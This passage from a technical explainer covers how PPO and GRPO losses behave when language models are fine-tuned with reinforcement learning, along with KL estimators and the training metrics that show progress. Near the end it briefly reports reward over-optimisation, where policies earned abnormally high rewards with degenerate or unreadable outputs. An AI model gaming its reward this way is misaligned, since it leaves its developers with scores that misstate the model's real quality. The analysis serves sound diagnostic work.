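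Some software caps the loss. Tianshou, an open-source reinforcement learning library, has a "dual clip" setting that stops a negative-advantage term from falling below c times the advantage, with a documented default of c = 5. If the advantages average zero, the loss then cannot exceed c/2 times the average absolute advantage. In the four-token example, that limit is 2.5, and the token with a ratio of 500 would count as if its ratio were 5.

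### The reset at each rollout

The loss resets with each rollout. When the policy generates new responses, the updated policy becomes the old policy, so every ratio returns to 1, and the software computes and whitens new advantages. The critic's value estimates now include the progress the policy has already made.

The one-parameter model makes this exact. Let the reward be 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and suppose one rollout's updates raise the probability of "yes" from p to p′ without reaching the clipping limits. In a large batch, the loss after those updates is

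$$L = -\frac{p'-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

which is minus the gain in expected reward, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. The table shows three rollouts from one successful run.

| Point in the run | Expected reward before | Expected reward after | Loss before the first update | Loss after the last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Middle | 0.500 | 0.525 | 0 | −0.05 |
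| Late | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0 | −0.05 |

The expected reward quadruples over the run, but the loss follows the same path after each rollout. The loss doesn't reveal damage either. If an update makes the policy worse, the loss still starts at zero on the next rollout, with advantages measured relative to the other new responses and to a lower expected reward.

The logged number is usually an average over all the updates on a rollout, which brings it even closer to zero. Huang and colleagues took four steps on each rollout, using the whole batch every time. The software computes the loss before each step, so the first value is 0. If the loss falls by 0.004 with each step, the four values are 0, −0.004, −0.008 and −0.012, and the log shows −0.006. The log never includes the effect of the fourth step, because the software computes the next loss on a new rollout.

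With only one update per rollout, every logged ratio is 1. If the software also whitens the advantages over the same batch, the logged loss will stay at zero for the entire run, apart from rounding error. Someone used to supervised training might well mistakenly conclude that the model isn't learning.

### What breaks the exact zero

In practice, the first loss on a rollout is often slightly above or below zero for several reasons unrelated to how good the policy is.

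Minibatches are the most common reason the loss differs from zero. If the software whitens a whole rollout before splitting it, each minibatch has a slightly different average advantage. For 1,000 independent tokens, the average would typically be about 0.03 from zero. Tokens in the same response tend to have similar advantages, so the real scatter is larger. The original PPO code avoids this by whitening each minibatch separately, according to the ICLR Blog Track post. Even then, only the first minibatch has ratios of exactly 1, because each update changes the policy. Qi and colleagues split each rollout of 1,024 responses into four minibatches and made one pass, so three quarters of their updates began with ratios other than 1.

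Dropout also changes the ratios, because its random choices differ each time the software computes a probability. Huang and colleagues disabled it because it made both the ratios and the KL penalty unreliable. Random noise in the ratios tends to make the first loss positive, because the clip limits chance gains in the objective but not chance losses. Suppose the noise sets half the ratios to 1.3 and half to 0.7, regardless of the advantages, which are again +1 or −1. The four combinations contribute 1.2, 0.7, −1.3 and −0.8, so the average is −0.05 and the loss is +0.05.

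Large runs often generate responses with one fast program and train with another. The two programs can give the same token slightly different probabilities because they round numbers or order their calculations differently. If the ratio uses the sampling program's probabilities, it won't be exactly 1 at the start. Some trainers recompute the old probabilities with the training program. This returns the starting loss to zero but only removes the mismatch from the log, because the responses still came from a slightly different distribution.

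A mismatch in settings has a much larger effect. Huang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. If there were only two possible tokens, one with a probability of 0.2 would drop to 0.12 at this temperature. If the training program didn't apply the temperature, that token would start with a ratio of 1.65, well past the clipping limit.

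The ICLR Blog Track post recommends checking that all the ratios are 1 for the first minibatch, and treats any other value as a bug. This is a good test when the same program does both the sampling and the training, as in the games and robotics tasks the post covers. It is too strict when a separate program does the sampling, because ratios of 1.01 are then ordinary, though a ratio of 1.65 would still be unusual.

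How the software averages the loss can also shift its starting value, as in supervised fine-tuning. Suppose a 10-token response has a whitened advantage of +3 on every token and a 90-token response has −1/3 on every token. Across all 100 tokens, the advantages have mean zero and variance 1, as whitening requires. But if the software averages within each response first and then across responses, the loss starts at −(3 − 1/3)/2, or about −1.33, far below the floor of −0.2 for a token average.

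Finally, some software, such as the PPO loss that PyTorch provides, doesn't whiten advantages at all by default. The loss then starts at minus the average raw advantage, which would be −0.42 for the three-token response above. With λ = 1, the average advantage is how much the rewards exceeded the critic's predictions on average, so a starting loss that stays well below zero means that the critic is too pessimistic. That can happen in a run that is improving quickly, because the critic lags behind the policy.

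### The older form of the loss

Simpler policy-gradient methods use the log-probability of each token instead of a ratio:

$$L_{\text{PG}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \hat A_t \ln\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t).$$

The probability ratio has the same gradient as the log-probability when the ratio is 1. This loss and PPO's therefore give the same gradient for the first update, although their values can be very different.

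Suppose the sampled tokens have an average log-probability of −1.5, and every sample gets a reward of +1, which the software uses in place of an advantage. The loss is 1.5. If every reward is −1 instead, the loss is −1.5. The expected gradient is zero in both cases, because a policy that always gets the same reward has no way to improve. OpenAI's guide proves this from the fact that probabilities sum to 1.

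The gradient from any one batch would not be zero. With a reward of +1, gradient descent makes whatever tokens the policy happened to sample more likely, and with −1 it makes them less likely. Both updates are pure noise, which is the practical reason to subtract a baseline such as the critic's prediction.

More generally, adding a constant b to every reward adds 1.5b to this loss without changing the expected gradient. In PPO's form without whitening, adding b to every advantage instead lowers the starting loss by b. The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so the level of either loss is also arbitrary unless whitening, or a critic that has learned the new level, removes the constant.

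The older loss can also fall because the policy is becoming more certain. If every reward stays at +1 while the average log-probability rises from −1.5 to −0.5, the loss drops from 1.5 to 0.5. That looks like a healthy supervised curve, even though the reward hasn't changed. With rewards of −1, the same change would raise the loss from −1.5 to −0.5.

This loss can start away from zero even when the advantages are whitened. If the four tokens from the worked example start with log-probabilities of −1, −3, −0.5 and −1.5, the loss is 0.5, because the good tokens were initially less likely on average than the bad ones. After the same updates as before, the loss is 0.295. That fall of 0.205 is close to the 0.20 by which PPO's loss would fall without clipping, but the starting value of 0.5 doesn't reflect the quality of the policy.

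This loss also has no lower bound, as the earlier example with negative rewards showed. Schulman and colleagues write that repeated steps on the same data often led to destructively large updates and gave results similar to or worse than PPO without clipping.

### The total loss in the log

Many training programs log a combined loss as well as the policy loss, or instead of it:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{PPO}} + c_V L_V - c_S S.$$

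L_V is the critic's squared error and S is the average entropy of the policy's next-token distribution. Subtracting the entropy lowers the loss when the policy spreads probability more evenly across tokens, which encourages it to keep trying alternatives. The weights c_V and c_S vary between programs.

The table applies several sets of weights to the same example values: a policy loss of −0.010, an average squared critic error of 0.20, and an entropy of 1.5 nats.

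| Weights | Critic's contribution | Entropy's contribution | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: 0.1 on the critic, no entropy bonus | +0.020 | 0 | +0.010 |
| The same, with an entropy weight of 0.01 | +0.020 | −0.015 | −0.005 |
| Tianshou defaults: 0.5 and 0.01 | +0.100 | −0.015 | +0.075 |
| PyTorch defaults: 1.0 and 0.01 | +0.100 | −0.015 | +0.075 |

The last two totals agree by coincidence. PyTorch's default critic loss halves the squared error for errors smaller than 1, but its weight is twice as large, which cancels the halving.

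The sign of the total loss depends as much on how its terms are weighted as on the run. If the policy and critic are separate networks, changing the critic's weight may hardly affect training. Schulman and colleagues call this weight irrelevant in that case, and with Adam the step size barely depends on it. However, the original code limits the combined size of both networks' gradients, so a heavily weighted critic can still shrink the policy's steps.

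The critic's loss is usually the largest term in the total, so a falling total often means only that the critic is getting better at predicting rewards. A rising total may also be harmless. With an entropy weight of 0.01, the total rises by 0.01 when the policy becomes more certain and its entropy drops from 1.5 to 0.5 nats, which is enough to cancel the whole policy loss in this example.

The *Logger* manual page for Stable-Baselines3, another widely used library, includes a sample PPO log with a policy loss of −0.00398, a value loss of 0.226 and a total loss of 0.245. The total is higher than its components can explain, since even with the value loss at full weight they sum to 0.222, and an entropy bonus would only lower that. This is probably because the total comes from a single minibatch while the components are averages over many. The average episode reward in the same log is −227,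 which can't be inferred from any of the losses.

### Whether the loss means nothing

Stable-Baselines3 says the policy loss value "does not have much meaning". OpenAI goes further and says the loss function "means nothing". As explained earlier, this is because the loss loses its connection to performance after one step.

That is right about the older loss, which is the one OpenAI's chapter discusses, and about any policy loss plotted over a whole run. It goes too far for PPO's loss within a single rollout. The change in performance between an old policy and a new one is exactly

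$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t A_{\text{old}}(s_t,y_t)\Big],$$

where A_old is the true advantage under the old policy, and the new policy writes the responses. The unclipped surrogate estimates almost the same quantity. It reweights each token by its ratio, so the token behaves as if the new policy had chosen it, but the text before that token still comes from the old policy. If the two policies are close, this makes little difference.

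A two-token task shows how the approximation becomes inaccurate. The first token is A or B, the second is right or wrong, and the reward is 1 only for A followed by the right token. The old policy gives every option a probability of 0.5, so its expected reward is 0.25. The table assumes exact advantages and unlimited samples.

| New probability of A | New probability of the right token after A | Actual change in expected reward | Change according to the surrogate |
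|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.56 | +0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.16 | 0.00 |

In the first row the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, just within the clipping range, and the estimate is good. In the last row the policy has learned what to do after A but has almost stopped choosing A. The surrogate doesn't reflect the resulting harm because it is still computed with A as half of the first tokens.

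So a small negative loss late in a rollout is in principle evidence of improvement, but in a language model it is usually weak evidence, because the true improvement per rollout is tiny. Suppose a run gains 5 points of reward over 1,950 rollouts of 50-token responses, and the advantages have a standard deviation of 0.5 before whitening. The average gain is 0.0026 points per rollout. Dividing by 50 tokens and by 0.5 gives a loss of about −0.0001. If the logged loss is −0.01, nearly all of it must come from something else, most likely from fitting the particular responses in the batch. The optimiser raises the probability of tokens that did well, whether or not luck was the reason, and then computes the loss on the same tokens.

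A fairer estimate would use responses the policy hasn't yet trained on. The later minibatches in the first pass over a rollout provide one, for the same reason that the first epoch of supervised fine-tuning gives an approximately held-out loss. From the second pass onwards, the estimate is too optimistic. Logs typically average all the passes, which hides the more useful estimate from the first pass.

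Schulman and colleagues plotted the clipped and unclipped surrogates along a straight line from a policy's old parameters through its updated ones, using the first update of a run on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The clipped surrogate stayed below the unclipped one and peaked at the updated policy, whose KL divergence from the old policy was about 0.02 nats. Beyond that point it fell, because clipping removed the gain from further probability changes in the right direction while changes in the wrong direction still lowered the objective. The plot shows that clipping makes the optimiser stop near the old policy. It doesn't show whether the surrogate matched the reward, since both curves came from the old policy's data.

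Their comparison of objectives is better evidence on that question. On the robotics tasks described earlier, the average score was 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty. The unclipped loss is never higher than the clipped loss at the same parameters, so the objective that allowed the lowest losses produced a worse average score than a random policy. One task, a running robot called HalfCheetah, had a very negative score, which makes the average look worse than a typical run. The scores for ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3 were 0.76 and 0.70, so the exact limit mattered much less than having one. Raising ε from 0.2 to 0.3 also moves the lower bound on the loss 50% further below zero, and in these experiments the average score fell.

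## How the loss behaves in GRPO and other critic-free methods

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several responses to a prompt instead of training a critic, the logged loss often starts at exactly zero and then rises while the model learns. With one update per rollout and equal weight for each response, the advantages cancel, leaving only a KL penalty in the logged loss. Averaging over tokens instead adds a second term, which depends on whether the better responses were longer.

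### One step of GRPO

A team at DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual page for TRL's implementation, divides each training step into four parts: generating responses, computing advantages, estimating the KL divergence and computing the loss.

The policy first writes G responses to a prompt, and a reward model or an answer checker gives response i a reward R_i. Its advantage is

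$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover only that group. Suppose four answers to a mathematics problem score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so in a correct answer a pointless opening sentence earns as much credit as the decisive step.

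In the original version, the loss is

$$L_{\text{GRPO}} = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{t=1}^{m_i}\big(C_{i,t} - \beta\,k_{i,t}\big).$$

Here m_i is the number of tokens in response i, and C_{i,t} is PPO's clipped term, which equals the probability ratio times the advantage when the ratio is within the clipping limits. The last term, k_{i,t}, estimates the divergence from the reference model at that token. PPO for language models usually subtracts this penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO puts it in the loss and differentiates it.

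REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), another critic-free method, computes each advantage as the reward minus the average of the other rewards in the group, without dividing by the standard deviation. The four answers above get advantages of +2/3, +2/3, −2/3 and −2/3. As Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, RLOO puts the KL penalty in the reward, so the penalty becomes part of the advantages, which still sum to zero.

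### Why the loss starts at zero and rises

Before the first update on a rollout, every ratio is 1. Each response's average clipped term is then just its advantage, and the advantages in a group sum to zero. The policy part of the loss is therefore zero, which leaves

$$L_{\text{GRPO}} = \beta \times \text{average KL estimate}.$$

With one update per rollout, this is the only value the software ever logs.

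The policy part still has a gradient. In the one-update case, TRL divides each token's probability by a copy of itself that the software treats as a constant. The quotient is always 1, but it gives the same gradient as the older log-probability loss, as the blog post *grpo loss* (2026) points out.

The policy and the reference model are usually identical at the start of training, so the KL estimate and the loss are both zero. The loss rises as the policy moves away from the reference model. Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Why Does GRPO Loss Start at Zero and Grow During OpenR1 Training?* relays this explanation from a discussion of Open R1, Hugging Face's open reproduction of DeepSeek R1. Quentin Gallouédec, who contributed GRPO to TRL, gave the same explanation on GitHub, according to a reply in the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*.

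The loss can rise while gradient descent is working. Each update trades a higher expected reward against a larger penalty, but the ratios return to 1 before the next log entry, so the logged loss shows only the penalty. In the earlier example with two responses and β = 0.5, the best policy was 0.328 nats from the reference, so a GRPO run that reached it would have seen its logged loss rise from 0 to 0.164.

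The forum thread contains a complete log from a small run in May 2025 that trained a model to choose settings for database queries. The software took one update per rollout with β = 0.04. All 48 log entries show a loss of 0.0, but the summary at the end gives an average training loss of 0.00002167. The 48 logged KL values average 0.000542, and multiplying that by 0.04 gives 0.00002168, so the formula fits almost perfectly. The zeros probably come from rounding to four decimal places.

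The reply assures the user that the model is definitely training because the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, stayed between 0.06 and 0.13. Those values show that the parameters were changing, but not that the model was improving. The average reward fell slightly, from 1.75 in the first half of the run to 1.70 in the second.

Many newer runs don't log the KL term. TRL and Unsloth now set its coefficient, β, to 0 by default. According to Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation*, Unsloth doesn't load a reference model when β is 0. Without the KL term, a run that weights each response equally and makes one update per rollout logs a loss of zero throughout, as PPO does with whitened advantages.

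### Several updates per rollout

If the software takes several updates on each rollout, the ratios move away from 1 and the policy part of the loss usually falls below zero, as in PPO. The reply in the forum thread suggests raising the number of passes over each rollout from one to four. That would make the loss move, but getting the loss to move is a poor reason to change a training setting. Hugging Face's logbook *Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1* (2025) reports that more passes made training converge faster but less stably. Çağatan and colleagues found that GRPO became unstable at around 8 passes and collapsed completely by 16 in most of their set-ups.

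The same recipe can also produce different logs in different libraries. Çağatan and colleagues report that verl, another training library, splits a rollout into minibatches and updates after each one, while TRL only repeats passes over the whole rollout. So even with a single pass over the rollout, verl may log clipped tokens and a non-zero policy loss where TRL does not.

The typical size of the loss also depends on the variant. GSPO computes one ratio for a whole response instead of one per token, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists clipping limits of 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above 1. With these limits, and advantages with mean zero and variance 1, the policy loss can't fall below −0.00035. The minimum with the usual PPO limits is −0.2, so a loss of −0.0002 is a large movement for GSPO.

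### Averaging over tokens instead of responses

The cancellation to zero depends on each response counting equally. Suppose a group contains a correct response of 100 tokens with an advantage of +1 and a wrong one of 300 tokens with an advantage of −1. Averaging over all 400 tokens gives a loss of

$$-\frac{100\times(+1) + 300\times(-1)}{400} = +0.5$$

before any update. The table compares this with the original average and with a third option, which divides by the number of responses times a constant, here 1,000 tokens.

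| Divisor | Loss before any update | Loss if the lengths are swapped | Weight of each token in the 100-token response | Weight of each token in the 300-token response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each response's own length | 0 | 0 | 1/200 | 1/600 |
| All tokens in the group | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1/400 | 1/400 |
| A constant 1,000 per response | +0.1 | −0.1 | 1/2,000 | 1/2,000 |

With token averaging, the starting loss is −Cov(m, Â)/m̄, by the covariance formula from supervised fine-tuning. It is positive when the better responses are shorter and negative when they are longer. If a model's correct answers gradually get longer and its wrong ones shorter, the logged loss can drift from +0.5 to −0.5 even if the model's accuracy stays the same.

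TRL's documentation now gives the token average as its main formula. The length term it introduces can easily be thousands of times larger than the KL term in the forum log, so a reader who expects a GRPO loss of zero should first check the averaging setting.

### The length effects behind DAPO and Dr. GRPO

The original average weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. If two wrong responses both have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, each token in the longer one gets a tenth of the weight. Training therefore favours longer responses among wrong answers and shorter ones among correct answers, where each token of a shorter response is reinforced more strongly.

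DAPO and Dr. GRPO, both from 2025, change the divisor to deal with this. DAPO averages over all tokens, so the two wrong responses get the same weight per token. According to Hugging Face, DAPO made this change because, in long chains of reasoning, a weak penalty on long responses leads to poorer outputs.

DAPO's loss still depends partly on response length because its divisor grows as responses get longer. If the 300-token wrong response in the table grew to 900 tokens, the weight of every token in the group would fall from 1/400 to 1/1,000. Dr. GRPO removes this effect by dividing by a constant, and Hugging Face recommends using the maximum response length. The policy gradient for a response is a sum over its tokens with no division by length, so dividing by a constant only rescales the gradient.

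It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The Open R1 logbook reports that the Dr. GRPO loss had little effect on rewards and caused no extra instability. But a length bias wouldn't show up first in rewards, so this result is weak evidence about the length of wrong answers.

Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 9 times in 10 and a hard one once in 10. Subtracting the mean gives a correct answer an advantage of 0.1 on the easy question and 0.9 on the hard one, which sensibly rewards the rarer success more. The standard deviation is 0.3 in both groups, so dividing by it raises these advantages to 0.33 and 3. For a question the model gets right half the time, the standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing only doubles the advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives very easy and very hard questions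 more weight relative to those in between.

If the advantages aren't divided by the group's standard deviation, the size of the update depends on the scale of the rewards. As a compromise, TRL can subtract the group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

### Groups with no policy gradient

If every response in a group gets the same reward, subtracting the mean makes every advantage zero, and the software typically adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero. The group then contributes nothing to the policy gradient in any update. This differs from the ordinary zero loss, where positive and negative advantages cancel in the loss value but not in the gradient. If β is above zero, the KL term still applies, so the group's only effect is to pull the policy towards the reference model.

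For a question that the model answers correctly with probability p, the chance that all G responses get the same mark is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that eight responses are all correct or all wrong is 0.8% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.9 and 92% at p = 0.99. As a model masters its training questions, it therefore has less and less to learn from, though each rollout takes just as much compute. Questions that are far too hard cause the same problem.

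TRL logs the fraction of samples in groups where every reward is the same. A chapter summary from Manning, a technical publisher, recommends a similar check using the standard deviation of the advantages, which shows whether any learning signal remains, since their average should be near zero by construction. If every group in a batch has uniform rewards and β is zero, the gradient norm is also zero and the model really has stopped learning.

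Scores from a reward model rarely tie exactly, but near-ties are also a problem. Scaling turns scores of 2.001 and 1.999 into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for scores of 1 and 0, so a difference that is probably noise produces a full-sized gradient.

### Three estimates of the KL divergence

Computing the exact KL divergence over whole responses would mean summing over every possible text, so the software estimates it from the sampled tokens. Write q for the reference model's probability of a sampled token divided by the policy's. Three common estimates are

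$$k_1 = -\ln q, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln q)^2, \qquad k_3 = q - 1 - \ln q.$$

Only k₁, which PPO's per-token penalty uses, can be negative on a sample. k₂ can't be negative because it is a square, and k₃ can't because ln q is at most q − 1. TRL uses k₃, so the KL term can't make its GRPO loss negative.

The table compares the three on the earlier example, where the probability of "yes" moved from 0.5 to 0.8. The true divergence is 0.193 nats, and its slope with respect to θ in the one-parameter model is 0.222.

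| Estimate | Value on "yes" | Value on "no" | Average under the policy | Expected slope as a term in the loss | Expected slope as a penalty in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.222 |
| k₂ | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.222 | −0.050 |
| k₃ | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.300 | −0.078 |

Both k₁ and k₃ have the correct average, but developers like k₃ because it varies about a third as much between samples. k₃ can still spike. If the policy samples a token to which it gave a probability of 0.001 and the reference model gives that token 0.5, then q is 500 and k₃ is about 493 nats. In a batch of 10,000 tokens, that token raises the average by about 0.05 nats.

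### The right value with the wrong gradient

The last two columns of the table show that a correct estimate of the divergence can have the wrong gradient. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found this mistake in several open-source projects and papers. The parameters affect the divergence through both the formula for each sample and how often the policy draws that sample. Automatic differentiation of the loss captures only the first effect, while putting the penalty in the reward captures only the second.

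For k₁, the first part averages to zero, which is why PPO can treat its penalties as constants. k₁ therefore gives the whole gradient as a reward penalty, but as a loss term it doesn't restrain the policy on average. As a loss term, k₂ has the wrong value but the right gradient for a single token. Differentiating k₃ gives 0.300 here, the slope of the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped. This still pulls the policy towards the reference, but with a different strength.

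Two papers repair k₃. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports the value of k₃ but uses the gradient of k₂. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) multiplies k₃ by a ratio that equals 1 but has a gradient. Differentiating both shows that, on fresh samples, the two repairs give the same value and gradient.

They correct the gradient for each token given the text before it. In a longer response, a token also affects the divergence at every later position, and summing the separate token gradients omits this effect. The 2025 paper on pitfalls describes this omission as a second common error and the result as a partial gradient at best.

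*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the errors matter for whole responses. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with RLOO advantages and five responses per prompt, placing k₁ or k₃ in either the reward or the loss. Only k₁ in the reward has the correct expected gradient for the whole response. Training with it was stable, and they report that configurations with unbiased gradients gave better models, on mathematics and on science questions outside the training domain.

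With k₁ in the loss, training was unstable for Qwen at β = 0.1 and 1, and for Llama at every β tested except 0.1. It should have resembled a run without a penalty, because the penalty's expected gradient is zero. The likely cause of the instability is that the penalty's gradient is zero only on average, so each batch adds noise in proportion to β.

Training collapsed with k₃ in the reward. The slope of −0.078 in the table suggests that this happened because the penalty has the wrong sign and pushes the policy further from the reference. The penalty is largest for tokens that the policy has already made rare, so it makes them even rarer.

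GRPO puts k₃ in the loss, and this trained stably even though its gradient is biased. A stable run with a plausible KL curve is therefore poor evidence that the software is optimising the intended objective. When the responses come from an older policy, none of the four placements has the correct expected gradient, although Shah and colleagues found that a KL penalty could still help stabilise such runs.

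## Measurements that show whether a reinforcement learning run is improving

The policy loss can look the same in a successful run and a failed one, so developers judge reinforcement learning by other curves. The most informative measurement is the quality of new responses to held-out prompts, judged by something other than the training reward. Judging responses this way takes a lot of resources, so most developers rely on quantities that are easier to measure and can reveal problems earlier.

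| Logged quantity | What it measures | Healthy curve | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on training prompts | Average score of the responses in each rollout | A noisy rise that slows down | A sudden jump, or a few responses with extreme scores |
| Reward on held-out prompts | The same score on fixed prompts outside the training set | Rises along with the training reward | Flat or falling while the training reward rises |
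| KL from the reference | How far the policy has moved, in nats | A smooth rise, levelling off under a strong penalty | A sudden jump |
| Entropy | Average uncertainty about the next token | A gradual fall | Near zero early in the run |
| Response length | Tokens per response, and the share cut off at the limit | Slow change | A rapid change in either direction, or many responses at the limit |
| Share of clipped tokens | Fraction of tokens past PPO's limits | Small and steady; about zero with one update per rollout | A steady climb |
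| Value loss | The critic's average squared error | Depends on how much rewards vary | A rise that the rewards don't explain |
| Explained variance | Share of the variation in rewards that the critic predicts | Rises towards 1 | Still near or below zero well into the run |

### Reward on training and held-out prompts

The average reward of a rollout is noisy because every rollout uses different prompts. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on mathematics problems with 48 prompts per batch and 16 responses to each. If pass rates vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.35 around an average of 0.5, the batch average has a standard error of about 0.05, nearly all of it due to which prompts were drawn. For their main curves, they tested the models on the same 1,000 held-out prompts every 100 steps, also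 with 16 responses each. With fixed prompts, only the sampling of responses adds noise between measurements, and the standard error is about 0.003.

Filtering prompts can also move the training curve without any change in the model. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped a prompt once the model's pass rate on it reached 0.9. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 0.95 and half 0.40, dropping the easy half lowers the average pass rate from 0.675 to 0.40. Reading the curve also requires knowing the reward scale. Khatri and colleagues' software gives a right answer +1 and a wrong one −1, so a mean reward of 0.2 is a pass rate of 0.60.

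Reward on held-out prompts shows whether the policy's gains carry over to new questions. But when the reward comes from a reward model, the same model scores both the training and held-out responses, so its errors can raise both curves even if the responses haven't improved.

### KL divergence and clipped tokens

A logged KL value may be a total for the whole response or an average per token. Huang and colleagues add up the log-ratios over each summary, while GRPO software usually reports the per-token average. For a 53-token summary, a total of 50 nats is about 0.94 nats per token.

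An accelerating KL curve is normal when there is no KL penalty. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that KL in that setting grows roughly with the square of the number of PPO steps. Plotting the square root of KL should therefore give a nearly straight line, which makes changes in the trend easier to spot.

The share of clipped tokens measures how often the updates on one rollout move a token's probability ratio outside PPO's limits. Some programs count every token outside the limits, while others count only those that have stopped affecting the gradient. A token with a negative advantage whose probability has risen by 30% counts under the first rule but not the second. A rising share usually means that the steps are too large, the responses are too old, or the sampling and training programs compute different probabilities for the same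 tokens.

It helps to log clipping at the upper and lower limits separately because the two affect entropy in opposite directions. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports this effect even with random rewards. It probably occurs because rare tokens reach a 20% limit most easily. The upper limit then stops their probability from rising further, which keeps probability on the common tokens. The lower limit stops their probability from falling further.

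The lowest clipped share isn't necessarily the best. When Khatri and colleagues raised DAPO's upper clipping limit, the reward at which training levelled off first rose and then fell.

### Value loss and explained variance

The value loss can rise while the policy and the critic are both improving, because it depends on how much the rewards vary. Explained variance corrects for this:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{target} - \text{prediction})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{target})}.$$

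Explained variance is 1 for a perfect critic, 0 for one that predicts the same value everywhere, and negative for one that does worse than a constant prediction. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) recommends training a critic until its value loss and explained variance are both "sufficiently low", but on this scale explained variance should be high.

The table shows a run where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The critic's predictions are correct on average throughout.

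| Pass rate | Variance of the reward | Explained variance | Value loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.2 | 0.038 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.2 | 0.038 |

From the first row to the second, the model gets ten times as many answers right and the critic explains more of the variation, yet the value loss more than triples. By the last row, the loss is back to its starting value, but the critic explains less than it did in the middle of the run.

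Explained variance ignores constant errors. If rewards suddenly rise by 0.5 and the critic hasn't caught up, the value loss rises by 0.25 while explained variance stays the same. A reader needs both numbers, along with the mean and variance of the rewards. High explained variance can also be misleading when the targets contain the critic's own predictions, as Qi and colleagues' experiment showed earlier.

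### Response length and truncation

In an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, response length revealed a fault in the critic. When they used ordinary PPO to train a model on mathematics problems that need long reasoning, its responses became much shorter and its validation accuracy fell as soon as training started. The reward came from a rule-based checker and did not favour short answers.

They traced the problem to the common practice of initialising the critic from a reward model. A reward model is trained only on its output at the last token, and its outputs at earlier tokens tend to be lower. The critic's predicted values therefore rose along each response, which gave early tokens larger advantages whether or not they helped. They fixed this by first training the critic on responses from a fixed policy, and by using λ = 1 for the critic's targets while keeping a lower λ for the policy.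 The score on AIME competition problems rose from 5.6 to 49.0. A plot of the average advantage at each token position would show this bias before the responses got shorter.

Responses can also become too long. A response that reaches the token limit usually has no final answer, so the checker marks it wrong even if the reasoning was good. Khatri and colleagues consider a high truncation rate (the share of responses cut off at the limit) a reliable warning of instability. In their runs with 768 responses per batch, training typically became unstable once the rate reached 10–15%, and performance didn't recover without intervention. With ScaleRL, their most stable recipe, the rate stayed below 5% for over 90% of training on an 8-billion-parameter model.

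### A stable loss during a collapse

Much of the case for watching these curves instead of the loss comes from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023). Zheng, Dou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model with plain PPO and compared its responses with those of the SFT model it started from. The training loss converged stably and the reward rose, but neither human nor GPT-4 judgements tracked the reward. The policy had settled into fixed patterns that earned abnormally high rewards.

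Other measurements did show the collapse. The KL divergence changed sharply, the responses became uniformly longer, and their perplexity under the policy fell. The drop in perplexity means the policy's entropy also fell, because perplexity measured on a model's own samples is roughly the exponential of its entropy. The distribution of scores also developed a long tail, which an average can hide.

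The reward model may have contributed to the longer responses. Zheng and colleagues looked at the Chinese test pairs where its scores disagreed most with human preferences. In each pair, it had scored the notably longer response higher, even though these responses tended to contain made-up facts.

They used the same metrics to judge possible fixes. Normalising the rewards and clipping them to a narrow range stabilised training for a while, but the metrics kept drifting, which suggested that training would still collapse later. Only a penalty on KL or on low entropy gave lasting stability.

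This is good evidence that a run can fail even when its loss is smooth. It is weaker evidence for the particular metrics, because the team chose them by comparing runs they already knew had gone well or badly. The experiment doesn't show how often the metrics would raise a false alarm. Response length is especially ambiguous now, because reasoning models often write longer responses as they improve.

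### High rewards for unreadable summaries

Huang and colleagues' two failed 1-billion-parameter runs reached a KL of about 50 and 85 nats. GPT preferred the summaries from these runs to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.25 points per summary from the reward, but the reward model scores were high enough to outweigh it.

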